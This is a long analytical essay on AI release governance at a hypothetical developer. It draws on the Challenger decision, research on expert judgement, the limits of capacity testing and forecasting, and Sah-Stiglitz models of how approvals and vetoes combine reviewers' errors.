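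NASA reviewed each flight at four levels. Contractors certified their parts at Level IV, and project managers at the space centres reviewed them at Level III. Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore, an associate administrator, chaired the final review at Level I.

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. In a conference call that evening they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Level III, disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

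Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

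The engineers' continuing opposition went no higher than their own managers, at Level IV. Mulloy testified that he knew nothing of the argument during the break, because the lines were on mute. The original recommendation against launching went no higher than Level III. Reinartz told the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II, although his deputy had urged him to alert Aldrich. At about 11:30 that night Mulloy called Aldrich to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but he didn't mention the O-rings.

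After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers either. The readiness paperwork for *Challenger* was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem. William Rogers, the commission's chairman, told four senior officials that recommendations had not been "fully understood by you or conveyed to you", as the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported at the time.

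Mulloy defended his silence on grounds that would make sense in Garicano's model. He argued that no launch rule had been broken, no waiver was needed, and his level settled many problems without taking them to Aldrich. He considered this a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. But a hierarchy that passes up only unsolved problems depends on someone admitting that a problem is unsolved, and here the people who judged the problem solved had argued against the warning.

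The engineers' case was also weaker that night than it looks now. A flight at 75°F had leaked soot past a seal too, and when asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, said that if the engineers had proved that all the seals would fail, they would have been wrong, because five didn't. The commission thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if the people deciding had known all the facts, but it reached that view after the accident.

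Still, nobody disputed the engineers' point that the launch would be colder than any before it and that they had no flight experience at such a temperature. Lund said afterwards that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it found itself trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work. Once the burden of proof had shifted, a lack of evidence counted in favour of launching. Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide. They could have kept that right and still treated the missing evidence as a reason to wait. NASA gave its engineers a separate line of technical authority only after it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003.

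### Whether anyone has the expertise for a release

The Thiokol engineers were experts on one joint, but deciding on a general release of Heron takes at least five kinds of expertise. The evaluation staff know the tests and their gaps. Security specialists know how attackers work and whether Larkfield would notice them. A biologist can tell whether an answer about a pathogen is correct, and whether it would get an untrained person past a step where such people usually fail. A lawyer knows what regulators in each market require of the company. To judge the effects on the public, Larkfield would want people who know how hospitals, banks and schools would cope with whatever Heron makes easy.

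Each of these people can be an expert in part of a subject and an amateur in the rest. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and poor at spotting signs of fraud. Heron's biologist may be excellent on laboratory work and no better than anyone else at guessing who would try to make a weapon. That guess is closer to intelligence analysis. A review of professions found that experienced people performed poorly in fields including intelligence analysis, staff selection and judging court cases, while livestock judges, test pilots and accountants did well.

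Public effects are even harder to predict. Kahneman and Klein describe Philip Tetlock's 15-year study of political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated specialists did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible because history on that scale is too complex to forecast. Predicting how Heron will change hospital security over five years is slightly less ambitious, but it is difficult for the same reason.

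The chief executive may well be the only person who hears from everyone, but she has had very little practice at putting together what they tell her, since she has probably released no more than a dozen frontier models, each different from the last.

A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right. People feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy, and they cannot tell by introspection whether a hunch comes from skill. Kahneman and Klein would instead check two conditions. The situation must contain stable links between identifiable signs and what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience produces expertise only when the task is predictable and the feedback is immediate and accurate.

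Quick feedback can still teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Releases mislead people in a different way, because each one that causes no visible harm suggests that the warnings were exaggerated. Mulloy reasoned similarly when he pointed to 24 successful flights under the existing launch rules. If Larkfield refuses a release, it never finds out whether the refusal prevented any harm, so cautious people don't learn much from experience either.

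### The eight decisions again

The table applies both conditions to Larkfield's register, using the feedback delays already in it. The last column shows who should decide when the choice depends on knowledge as well as the grade.

| Decision | Regular patterns | Prompt, clear feedback | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a frontier training run | Many, for common faults | Fairly (2 weeks) | Evaluation manager in routine cases, otherwise head of safety |
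| Deploy internally with tools | Few | No (5 months) | Chief executive |
| Give limited outside access | Some, in how applicants protect accounts | Partly (1 month) | Head of security |
| Make a general hosted release | Few | No (6 months) | Chief executive |
| Publish the weights | Very few | No (1 year) | Chief executive |
| Make a minor update | Many | Yes (1 week) | Engineer |
| Waive or lower a safety threshold | Very few | No (1 year) | Chief executive |
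| Make an emergency stop | Many, for familiar alerts | Yes (1 day) | Engineer on duty |

Larkfield moves the training decision from a department head to the evaluation manager. The decision comes up every few days during a run, and the manager sees the same monitors each time and soon learns whether a worrying reading meant anything. He also has no proposal of his own to defend, since the head of research proposed the run. However, his experience covers ordinary faults, and two weeks is too short to reveal a rare and serious one. He therefore decides only while every reading stays within the range of earlier runs. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise, so he can also send a case up because it looks odd to him.

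The decision about limited access stays with a department head but moves to the head of security. Under the grading rule, any department head could have made it, including the head of product, who wanted to admit her five largest customers. The head of security is better placed to judge how well an applicant guards its accounts, and she gets some feedback on that within a month. She has no special insight into what an applicant will do with Heron a year later, so the product team should still tell her what it knows about its customers.

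The engineer on duty keeps the authority to order an emergency stop, partly because there is little time to decide, but more importantly because the stop can be reversed. Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for letting a subordinate act without approval when the superior can reverse the action later, with some loss. This suits a stop, since the chief executive can restart the job the next morning, but not publishing the weights, which she could never reverse. If an alert is unfamiliar, the engineer shouldn't rely on intuition. Larkfield's rule covers that case by stopping a suspect job when nobody decides in time.

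Decisions about minor updates stay where they are, and a simple scoring rule might work better for many of them than an engineer's impression. Kahneman and Klein cite a comparison of human judgement with mechanical rules across 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63, the humans did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Such a rule needs many similar cases, a measurable result and fairly stable conditions. Larkfield has hundreds of small updates to learn from, but far too few frontier releases.

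The other four decisions stay with the chief executive, although she doesn't meet the two conditions for them. Nobody else at Larkfield does either, so the case for deferring to one expert's overall judgement is weak. Her advantages are that she can weigh what the different specialists know and is responsible for more than one department. To draw out the specialists' doubts, she could use Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why.

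Specialists can still settle some of the facts behind these four decisions, and the chief executive should have to accept their findings on those facts. Suppose Larkfield's threshold is that a skilled attacker with $50,000 and a month must not be able to break into a hospital network using Heron, and testers playing that attacker succeed in two attempts out of five. The chief executive can't record that Heron passed, but she can hold the release, restrict it or order a second test by different people. She can also propose to waive the threshold, which is a separate decision, graded A in the register.

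The same applies when the testers find that nobody knows whether the model is safe. If the release version can use a tool that the testers never tried, they report it as untested, and she has to treat its safety as unproven. The Thiokol engineers could have reported that the seals' safety was unproven below 53°F without having to prove that the seals would fail.

A binding finding gives the testers a good deal of real authority, because they choose what to test and how to describe the result. Larkfield therefore binds the chief executive only to findings that a second team could check, which is close to Aghion and Tirole's hard evidence. She is bound by a finding that "two attempts in five succeeded", but "Heron will cause a major hospital breach within a year" is a forecast, which she may weigh as she likes. The lawyers can bind her on whether Larkfield has filed a report that a regulator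 requires, but their prediction that the regulator won't mind is only advice. There may be hardly any findings on the wider effects on the public, so that part of the decision will rest on her own judgement.

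## Choosing the deciders and the limits of measuring cognitive capacity

Larkfield's register gives the decisions that depend most on personal judgement to the post of chief executive rather than to a named person. Suppose the board wants a deputy who can make the chief executive's grade A decisions when she is away, and has three internal candidates. A consultant offers to measure each candidate's cognitive capacity (the ability to handle complex, uncertain and long-running problems) and recommend whoever scores highest.

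### What a capacity score leaves out

A decider also needs knowledge, judgement and integrity. A brilliant mathematician might follow every link between Heron's tests, its customers and its likely attackers, yet not know what a break-in looks like in a network log. Judgement includes knowing how much evidence is enough. Integrity means acting on a conclusion even when doing so requires personal sacrifice. Robert Lund understood the engineers' case against launching *Challenger* but gave way under pressure, and it is not clear that a higher capacity score would have helped him resist.

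Jaques made a similar distinction. *Models and Theories of Executive Leadership* (Zaccaro, 1996) reviews ten years of research on senior leaders for the US Army Research Institute, which had funded much of that research. According to the review, Jaques considered a person's potential capacity more or less fixed and separated it from knowledge, skills, values and temperament, which training can change more easily. So even under Jaques's theory, the consultant would be measuring only part of what the board needs to know. For example, a very capable deputy who badly wanted a launch might just find better arguments for it.

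### Capacity that grows on a timetable

In Jaques's theory, capacity develops in steps that match the management strata, and each person moves through them at a predictable rate. *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations* (Worth and Brooks, 1983), written by two officers at a US military college, describes the idea. Jaques drew growth curves meant to predict the level a person could eventually reach from their age and present capacity. A 25-year-old with the potential for Stratum V would already show imagination and creativity, but their judgement would still be faulty.

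Worth and Brooks thought the armed forces might use this to spot future top leaders when they joined, and to fill key posts quickly in a mobilisation. Their pilot study doesn't support such a plan, because they asked commanders about the longest tasks assigned to subordinates, which measures jobs and not people. The plan's mistakes would also be hard to detect. If Larkfield ruled out a 25-year-old because of a curve, it would never see how she would have decided at 45.

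Some evidence suggests that people can learn the skills involved. Zaccaro describes an experiment by the psychologist Siegfried Streufert and others, in which managers did a simulated management task before and after training. Those who learned both what to do and how to structure their thinking improved most, those who learned only what to do improved less, and an untrained group didn't improve. Jaques could answer that training helps people use their capacity but doesn't increase it. But a board sees only the performance, so it can't tell a candidate with limited capacity from one who has never had the training.

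### The two-hour interview

The best-studied procedure built on the theory is Career Path Appreciation. The interviewer presents nine sets of six cards. Each card has a phrase describing a way of working, and the six in a set represent different levels of capacity. The candidate chooses the phrases closest to and furthest from the way she likes to work and explains why. She also completes a symbol-sorting task. The interviewer then judges her present level and uses the growth curves to predict her future one.

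Scoring requires substantial expertise in Jaques's theory and, according to the method's developers, an assessor with at least Stratum IV capacity as the theory defines it. This makes it hard for someone who doubts the theory to check a score, because the criteria for assessors come from the same theory.

Trained assessors agree fairly well. In two classes of colonels at the US Army War College, the correlation between different assessors' ratings was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nobody had tested whether the same person gets the same score on a second occasion, even though the quality being measured is supposed to be stable.

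The assessors agree with one another, but it is less clear what their scores measure. In a study of 44 students at two senior military colleges, interview scores correlated at between 0.23 and 0.57 with breadth of perspective and with instructors' ratings of strategic thinking and potential to become a general. The researcher expected no correlation with personality style, but the scores correlated at 0.63 with a questionnaire that distinguishes people who like to do things differently from people who prefer to improve existing methods. This correlation was stronger than those with any of the qualities the interview was meant to track. Three further studies, of undergraduates, suggested that the interview measures a liking for ambiguity as well as capacity.

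The most impressive figures come from Gillian Stamp, the psychologist who developed the interview. She assessed 182 managers in four organisations, predicted the level each would reach, and compared her predictions with their actual levels 4 to 13 years later. The correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, while other methods of predicting work potential averaged 0.34.

Stamp's study is evidence that the interview predicts promotion, but its figures may overstate how well. A manager's present rank is already a good predictor of his rank four years later, especially in a sample that spans several ranks, and Zaccaro gives no figure for how well present rank alone would have predicted it. If the employers saw the predictions, they may also have promoted people accordingly.

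Promotion is also a poor measure of how well someone makes decisions. Standard Oil of New Jersey ran a programme to identify future managers early, and Carlson (1999) reports that finding a realistic measure of managerial success was one of its hardest problems. The researchers settled on two measures, one combining job level with speed of advancement and the other based on the highest level a person seemed likely to reach. At an AI developer, someone could rise quickly by getting products out on time, so even a test that predicted promotion perfectly might favour people who approve releases too readily.

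Zaccaro found the interview's reliability acceptable and its predictions useful for selection, but concluded that its construct validity, meaning the evidence that it measures the quality it claims to measure, "has not been amply demonstrated". He didn't think this ruled it out as a selection tool. That seems reasonable for ordinary management posts, where an employer may be content to predict who will rise. Larkfield's board has more reason to care what the score measures, because it wants someone who will sometimes refuse what the rest of the company wants.

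### Scoring the way people argue

In *Human Capability* (1994), Jaques and Kathryn Cason recorded people discussing a question that mattered to them and scored the structure of each argument, regardless of whether its conclusion was right. In the simplest structure, a speaker gives separate reasons, any of which might be enough on its own. In the second, she combines several reasons that prove little alone. In the third, she builds a chain in which each event leads to another. In the fourth, she follows several chains at once and weighs them against one another. The four structures repeat at higher levels of abstraction.

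On Jaques and Cason's measure, a candidate for deputy would score low for saying "I'd delay Heron because the tests aren't finished" and high for tracing how a delay would affect a rival's launch, how that launch would affect the regulator, and how both would change the case for waiting. Jaques and Cason compared their scores with managers' judgments of the same people's capability and reported close agreement, but this may only mean that managers are impressed by the same kind of talk.

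The method also has an awkward implication for release decisions. The strongest point against launching *Challenger* was that no shuttle had ever flown in such cold weather, a single reason that needs no chain of consequences to support it. Most of the complicated reasoning that night was in favor of launching.

### Generals and dispatches

The US Army's interviewers also asked generals and senior civilians which abilities their work required and counted how many mentioned complex thinking. Zaccaro points out that people tend to describe themselves flatteringly and may not know which of their abilities make them effective.

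Tests of officers up to the rank of colonel gave firmer results. Colonels produced better solutions to ill-defined problems than junior officers did, and divergent thinking (the ability to come up with varied ideas) increased with rank. But Zaccaro found no study that measured such skills in generals and related them to the generals' performance. Studies of business executives did find a link between such skills and company performance, though intelligence, social skill or temperament might explain it.

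One historical study shows how easily such a link can mislead. It scored the complexity of thought in the dispatches and letters of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee and five of his opponents. Lee scored well above the opposing commander in three battles that the study counted as victories against heavy odds, and below him in two of the three that he lost. However, the victories came first, and by the later battles Lee had fewer men and supplies and had been fighting for years. His thinking may have become simpler because he was losing. A company that analysed its executives' emails might likewise find complex thought wherever things were going well.

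It is also unclear whether a deputy needs to think unusually far ahead. Some executives could picture the far future, but Zaccaro found no evidence that this was necessary or even useful for their work. In a study of eight companies, performance was more closely related to the mix of short and long projects an executive handled than to the length of the longest project.

### Watching people decide

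Streufert's simulation records what people do instead of asking how they like to work. *Data Collection Via a Quasi-Experimental Simulation Technology* (Streufert, Pogash and Piasecki, 1986) starts from the view that most senior executives are already highly intelligent, well trained and experienced, so these qualities don't separate excellent executives from mediocre ones. In the simulation, a participant spends several hours managing an imaginary situation on a computer while new information keeps arriving.

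The computer places each decision on a grid, with time along one side and types of decision along the other. It links each decision to the information that prompted it and to later decisions it was meant to prepare for. Decisions that follow a strategy form connected sequences on the grid, and those that only react to messages appear as scattered points. In 1986 the researchers calculated 37 basic measures from the grid and 12 derived ones. Streufert, Pogash and Piasecki (1988), in *Simulation-Based Assessment of Managerial Competence*, tested the reliability and validity of 20 measures on two separate samples.

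The simulation has something in common with a release decision. *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition*, a later study that used the simulation, describes its conditions as volatile, uncertain and complex, with delayed feedback. Computer scoring also removes the assessor's opinion. But the grid mainly measures how people connect their decisions, on the assumption that training and experience have already taught them the right responses. For a new frontier model, there may be nobody who knows them.

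*Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?* (Satish, Mendell and colleagues, 2012) summarizes the simulation's record to that point. Scores on different versions of the simulation correlated at 0.72 to 0.94. Scores also correlated above 0.60 with success, as judged by colleagues and shown by income, job level and promotions. These measures of success have the same weakness as Stamp's. Streufert co-wrote the paper, and his consultancy offered the simulation to companies.

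The experiment raises another doubt. Twenty-two people, mostly students, took the test three times in one day with different amounts of carbon dioxide in the room. When the concentration rose from 600 to 2,500 parts per million, the average strategy score fell by 94 per cent. Satish and colleagues wrote that some of the effects were so large "as to almost defy credibility" and asked others to repeat the work. Whether carbon dioxide or something else caused the drop, scores can change so much within a day that Larkfield's board could hardly treat one session as a measure of a fixed capacity.

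### General ability tests

A general ability test, which poses problems in words, numbers and patterns, is cheaper and far better studied than any of these methods. For many years personnel psychologists put its correlation with job performance at about 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered this estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They argued that earlier researchers, who had scaled up the correlations observed among employees to estimate those among all applicants, had often scaled them up too far.

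| Measure | What researchers compared it with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Career Path Appreciation, 44 students | Breadth of perspective and instructors' ratings | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Career Path Appreciation, 182 managers | Job level 4 to 13 years later | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| Streufert's simulation | Colleagues' judgement, income, job level and promotions | Above 0.60 |
| General ability test | Job performance, mostly as rated by supervisors | 0.31 |
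| Structured interview | Job performance, mostly as rated by supervisors | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interview | Job performance, mostly as rated by supervisors | 0.19 |

The last three figures come from Sackett and colleagues, who combined many studies of many jobs. The highest figures in the table come from far fewer studies, which were done by people with a stake in the method and used career success as the comparison. Those figures don't show that either method would beat a structured interview at finding a good deputy. None of the figures in the table comes from comparing people's scores with whether their decisions turned out to be right.

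With a correlation of 0.31, the higher scorer of two people drawn at random will be the better performer about 60 per cent of the time. That is useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people. The board's candidates, however, have already come through selective universities, hiring tests and years of promotion, so their scores probably lie close together.

Suppose all three come from the top tenth on the test. The spread of scores within that group, measured by the standard deviation, is about 0.41 times the spread among everyone. If *r* is the correlation among everyone and *u* is this ratio, the correlation within the group is

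*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²) = 0.31 × 0.41 / √(1 − 0.096 + 0.016) ≈ 0.13.

The higher scorer of two candidates would now be the better performer about 54 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than by chance. The test would account for less than 2 per cent of the differences in performance among candidates.

The formula assumes that selection was based on the test score itself and that nobody below the cutoff was selected. Real companies select on degrees, interviews and reputation, which are only partly related to ability, so the correlation would probably fall less than the formula predicts. A release decider still needs intelligence, despite the low figure. All three candidates have plenty of it, and the remaining differences are little help in predicting which of them would be best.

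### Counting mistakes

The board could ignore tests and look at how often each candidate's past approvals went wrong. Suppose one decider's approvals go wrong 2 per cent of the time and another's 5 per cent. This is a large difference, since the second causes two and a half times as many bad releases. A statistician would usually want enough cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (80 per cent power), with no more than a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference where there is none. The number of decisions needed from each person is roughly

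(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585.

A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so each decider would need about 590 decisions. If Larkfield makes six major release decisions a year and one person makes them all, that person would need 98 years. A company that made 30 a year would need almost 20 years, and few of its models from the first year would resemble those from the last.

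A short record without mistakes is weak evidence. The chance of 12 approvals without a failure is 0.98¹² ≈ 78 per cent for the better decider and 0.95¹² ≈ 54 per cent for the worse one. If the board initially thought a candidate equally likely to be either, a clean record of 12 would raise the chance that he is the better one from 50 to about 59 per cent. Most boards would probably draw a much stronger conclusion from a dozen successful launches.

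These figures also assume that Larkfield can tell when an approval has gone wrong, that the cases are equally hard and that they are independent of each other. A candidate who only handled easy launches could have a perfect record. Refusals are even harder to score than approvals. Larkfield makes enough minor updates that it could compare the engineers who approve them within a few years, but skill at judging small updates may not carry over to frontier releases.

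### Evidence that arrives sooner

Forecasts let a board gather evidence about judgement without waiting for a disaster. Larkfield can ask its senior staff to put probabilities on events whose outcomes it will soon know, such as whether outside testers will get past Heron's safeguards within two weeks, or whether the next training checkpoint will pass the hospital-network test. Four such questions a week would give each person a record of about 200 forecasts a year.

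A forecaster is calibrated if events she calls 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose that 20 of 100 safeguards fail, and one candidate gives every safeguard a 20 per cent chance of failing. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which safeguards to fix. Another candidate is also well calibrated, but she distinguishes the riskier safeguards from the safer ones. She gives 25 of them a 60 per cent chance of failing, and 15 of those fail. She gives the other 75 a 7 per cent chance, and five of those fail.

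The Brier score measures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the result, counting a failure as 1 and no failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The first candidate scores 0.16 and the second about 0.11. The second candidate has shown that she can tell strong safeguards from weak ones, which is close to what a release decider has to do.

Accuracy in forecasting the next fortnight is weaker evidence of how well someone will judge a release whose effects may last five years. People can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions or by influencing the outcomes, as a head of research could if he forecast when his own team would finish. Larkfield therefore gives every candidate the same questions and leaves out any whose outcome a candidate can affect.

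Everyone may also be wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate past forecasts), reported in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. If Larkfield's whole staff expects Heron's successor to need a year to reach a dangerous threshold and it gets there in five months, a ranking of colleagues would not reveal that even the best forecaster among them may have been badly wrong.

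Larkfield can record the direction of errors as well as their size. If its models keep reaching thresholds earlier than the staff expected, the company can test more often and prepare safeguards sooner, whoever holds the deputy's post. But the institute's finding is about the speed of progress, and someone who underestimates what models can do may still overestimate the harm they will cause.

A structured interview can assess what forecasts miss. Every candidate answers the same questions, and the interviewers score each answer on a scale they agreed on beforehand. Larkfield's board asks each candidate to describe a time they delayed something a superior wanted, explain the consequences, and name people who can confirm the story. The board then calls those people. This reveals more about integrity than asking candidates whether they would stand up to pressure, since they would all say yes.

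The board can also test candidates on past release decisions. Each candidate gets the evidence for one decision, with the names and the outcome removed, and has one hour to approve, refuse or ask for more tests. In one case the release version includes a tool that nobody tested, and the product team has already promised customers a date. Each assessor scores the candidate's reasons before comparing notes with the others. Assessors give no marks for a good outcome in the real case, because a reckless approval can turn out well.

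Simulations measure some abilities better than others. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* compared doctors' choices in simulated emergencies with their real decisions about which injured patients to transfer to another hospital. Skill at telling serious cases from minor ones in the simulation matched real performance only among doctors who saw many injured patients. Doctors' general willingness to transfer patients in the simulation was unrelated to what they did at work.

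A developer's release deciders resemble the doctors with few patients. A rehearsal may show that a candidate notices the untested tool, but not whether he would refuse the launch if refusing meant losing a large part of his own wealth. The willingness to say no is what failed to carry over from the simulation.

### When a weak measure is still worth using

Larkfield will have to choose somebody, and a defender of measurement could fairly point out that without it, boards often appoint the candidate they know best or the one who talks most confidently. Human judgement seldom beat mechanical rules in the comparison that Kahneman and Klein cite. Based on the figures from Sackett and colleagues, a structured interview would pick the better of two ordinary applicants about 64 per cent of the time, and an informal chat about 56 per cent. The gap would be narrower for candidates as similar as Larkfield's,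 but a structured interview costs very little more than a chat.

This is a good argument for structure but a much weaker one for ranking the three candidates by capacity. Larkfield's board uses an ability test only to exclude anyone who would struggle with the material. It gives more weight to the interviews, rehearsals and forecasts, and treats two candidates with similar results as equal. A two-point difference on a test shouldn't outweigh a colleague's account of how someone behaved under pressure.

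Measures can be unfair in ways that matter for the decision. Jaques's growth curves use age, so an interviewer who rated a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old at the same present capacity would predict a higher final level for the younger one. Career Path Appreciation may favour people who like to do things differently, but a release decider sometimes needs to insist on finishing the checklist. A method that scores how people argue may favour candidates speaking their first language. Sackett and colleagues report each method's validity alongside the average difference in scores between Black and white candidates, because an employer who relies on the methods with the largest differences may exclude good people for a small gain in accuracy.

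Candidates also learn what a test rewards. The researchers who studied Career Path Appreciation in undergraduates doubted that the armed forces would ever use it widely, partly because it was expensive and vulnerable to compromise. Anyone who knows the theory can guess which of six cards represents the highest level. Streufert's training experiment suggests that practice and instruction can also raise performance in a simulation. If the deputy's post carries a large pay rise, the board should expect candidates to pay for coaching, and should change its rehearsal cases each time.

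The greatest danger may come after the appointment, if the deputy uses her score to dismiss objections. Suppose a certificate places the new deputy in Stratum VI, above everyone else at Larkfield. A tester reports that attackers broke into the mock hospital network in two of five attempts, and the deputy replies that the tester lacks the capacity to see the whole picture. The certificate is not evidence about Heron, but a junior employee may find it hard to argue with. Larkfield therefore keeps the scores in the board's appointment file and lets no one cite them in a discussion about a release. The tester's finding binds the deputy as it would bind the chief executive.

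## Setting approvals, vetoes and the route upwards

Even after a tester establishes a fact about Heron, Larkfield still has to decide whether to release the model. Several people will have a say, so the company has to decide how many of them must agree and what happens when they don't. Requiring more signatures holds back more unsafe models, but also more safe ones.

### What another signature does

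*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), compares how two organisational structures combine the mistakes of reviewers who sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project reaches the second reviewer only if the first approves it, and it needs both approvals. In what the paper calls a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to another, and one approval is enough. If the reviewers are equally good in both structures, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and fewer good ones.

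Suppose three people review each of Larkfield's models. Each reviewer independently approves a safe model 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent of the time. If all three must approve, a safe model gets through 72.9 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 0.8 per cent of the time. If two approvals are enough, those figures rise to 97.2 per cent and 10.4 per cent.

| Approvals needed | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
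|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 48.8% |

Unanimity and two-out-of-three approval give different results only when the vote splits two to one in favour. If one model in ten is unsafe, then among 1,000 models about 219 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones would get exactly two approvals. Unanimity would block all of these, which is nearly 23 safe models for each unsafe one. It is therefore the better rule only if releasing an unsafe model does more than about 23 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

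Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general condition. If *s* and *u* are the chances that one reviewer approves a safe and an unsafe model, requiring all *n* approvals is better than requiring *n* − 1 when

(share unsafe × cost of a bad release) / (share safe × cost of a blocked good one) > ((1 − *s*) / (1 − *u*)) × (*s* / *u*)^(*n* − 1).

With three reviewers, the right-hand side is about 2.5, and multiplying it by nine (the number of safe models for each unsafe one) gives the figure of 23. If a third of the models were unsafe, the figure would drop to about five. With five reviewers and one model in ten unsafe, it rises to about 461. Each further signature a company requires is therefore justified only if the disaster it could prevent is even worse.

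Some of Larkfield's grade A decisions could pass even that test, since the worst outcomes include deaths on a large scale. Blocking a release also usually does less harm than it seems to, because the company can fix the model and try again. Many grade B decisions would not pass, and for those, one good decider and one well-chosen veto holder are probably enough. Nobody knows how often release reviewers make mistakes, so the invented percentages are useful for comparing rules but not for predicting how many unsafe models would be released.

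### Reviewers who make the same mistake

The low figure for unanimity depends on the reviewers judging independently. Larkfield's three reviewers might all read the same two-page summary, or two of them might wait to see what the chief executive thinks. Suppose that half the time they in effect share one judgement, and the other half they judge separately. Unanimity then lets through 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4 per cent of unsafe models. That is 13 times the 0.8 per cent let through when all three always judge independently, and the same as if release needed approval from only two of three independent reviewers.

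Adding reviewers hardly reduces the share of unsafe models released. With five reviewers who share a judgement half the time, a unanimity rule still lets through 10.0 per cent of unsafe models, while the share of safe models released falls from 81 to 75 per cent. If the original three reviewers shared a judgement only a quarter of the time, 5.6 per cent of unsafe models would get through. Larkfield would do better to pay for a second set of tests than to add two vice presidents as reviewers. Larkfield gives one reviewer the raw records of the model's behaviour and another the results from outside testers, and asks each to write an opinion before seeing anyone else's.

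Reviewers may also take less care when they know that others will check the same thing. In an earlier draft of their article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) let reviewers choose their own standards. Those in a hierarchy set a lower bar than those in a polyarchy because someone else would recheck their approvals. Suppose each of Larkfield's three reviewers becomes less careful and approves 40 per cent of unsafe models. Requiring unanimity would then let through 6.4 per cent of them, more than the 4 per cent that two careful reviewers would pass.

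This effect can reverse the ranking of the two structures. In one of the draft's worked examples, where a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, the polyarchy does better when most projects are bad, whereas a worse mix of projects favoured the hierarchy when standards were fixed. The example is too simple to justify letting any one person launch a frontier model, but it shows that the protection a company gets from three signatures depends on how the signers behave. Larkfield makes each reviewer solely responsible for a particular check, so that nobody can leave it to a colleague.

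Larkfield would gain little from having reviewers assess a model one after another. Later reviewers would not have to assess models that earlier ones had rejected, but with nine models in ten safe, this would save only about 15 per cent of reviews. If each review takes two days, three in a row take six days, which is longer than the whole decision window for a general release. Reviewing at the same time takes two days and keeps the second reviewer from relying on the first one's approval.

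### Few vetoes, on stated grounds

Sah and Stiglitz point out that if coordination takes no time or effort, a project that needs everyone's approval fares exactly like one that goes ahead unless someone vetoes it. The two rules differ when somebody doesn't answer, because the release then waits under the approval rule but goes ahead under the veto rule. For grade A approvals, Larkfield requires each veto holder to state in writing that she is not using her veto, so a model can't be released just because someone didn't read an email.

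Each additional veto, like each additional required signature, reduces the share of safe models that the company releases. If eight people each held a veto, and each independently let 90 per cent of safe models pass, the company would release only 43 per cent of its safe models. People would soon look for ways round the process, for instance by calling a release an extended trial.

Larkfield therefore lets many people comment on a release but very few veto it. The head of safety can veto a release on three grounds: the model has crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, the release version includes something the testers didn't adequately test, or someone has withheld or altered evidence. The head of security can veto it if the company could not protect the weights or cut off an abusive account. Neither can veto a release over a disagreement about strategy or a general unease, though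 either can take her unease to the board's safety committee.

Nobody can list in advance every danger that might justify a veto. OpenAI's memorandum with California therefore lets a committee halt a model even if it meets every threshold. Larkfield copies the idea and gives its board committee one veto with no list of grounds, but the committee must still write down its reasons.

### Four places for the final word

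The company must also decide who has the final word when people disagree. The table's entries are judgements based on how these roles usually work, not measurements.

| Final decider | Speed | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Hours | Broad, seldom deep | Large stake in the company's value | One name, answerable to the board | Trade-offs between departments when the company can reverse the choice |
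| Executive committee | Days | Several specialities | Shares, and jobs that depend on the chief executive | Easily blurred | Members hold different evidence and any of them can refuse |
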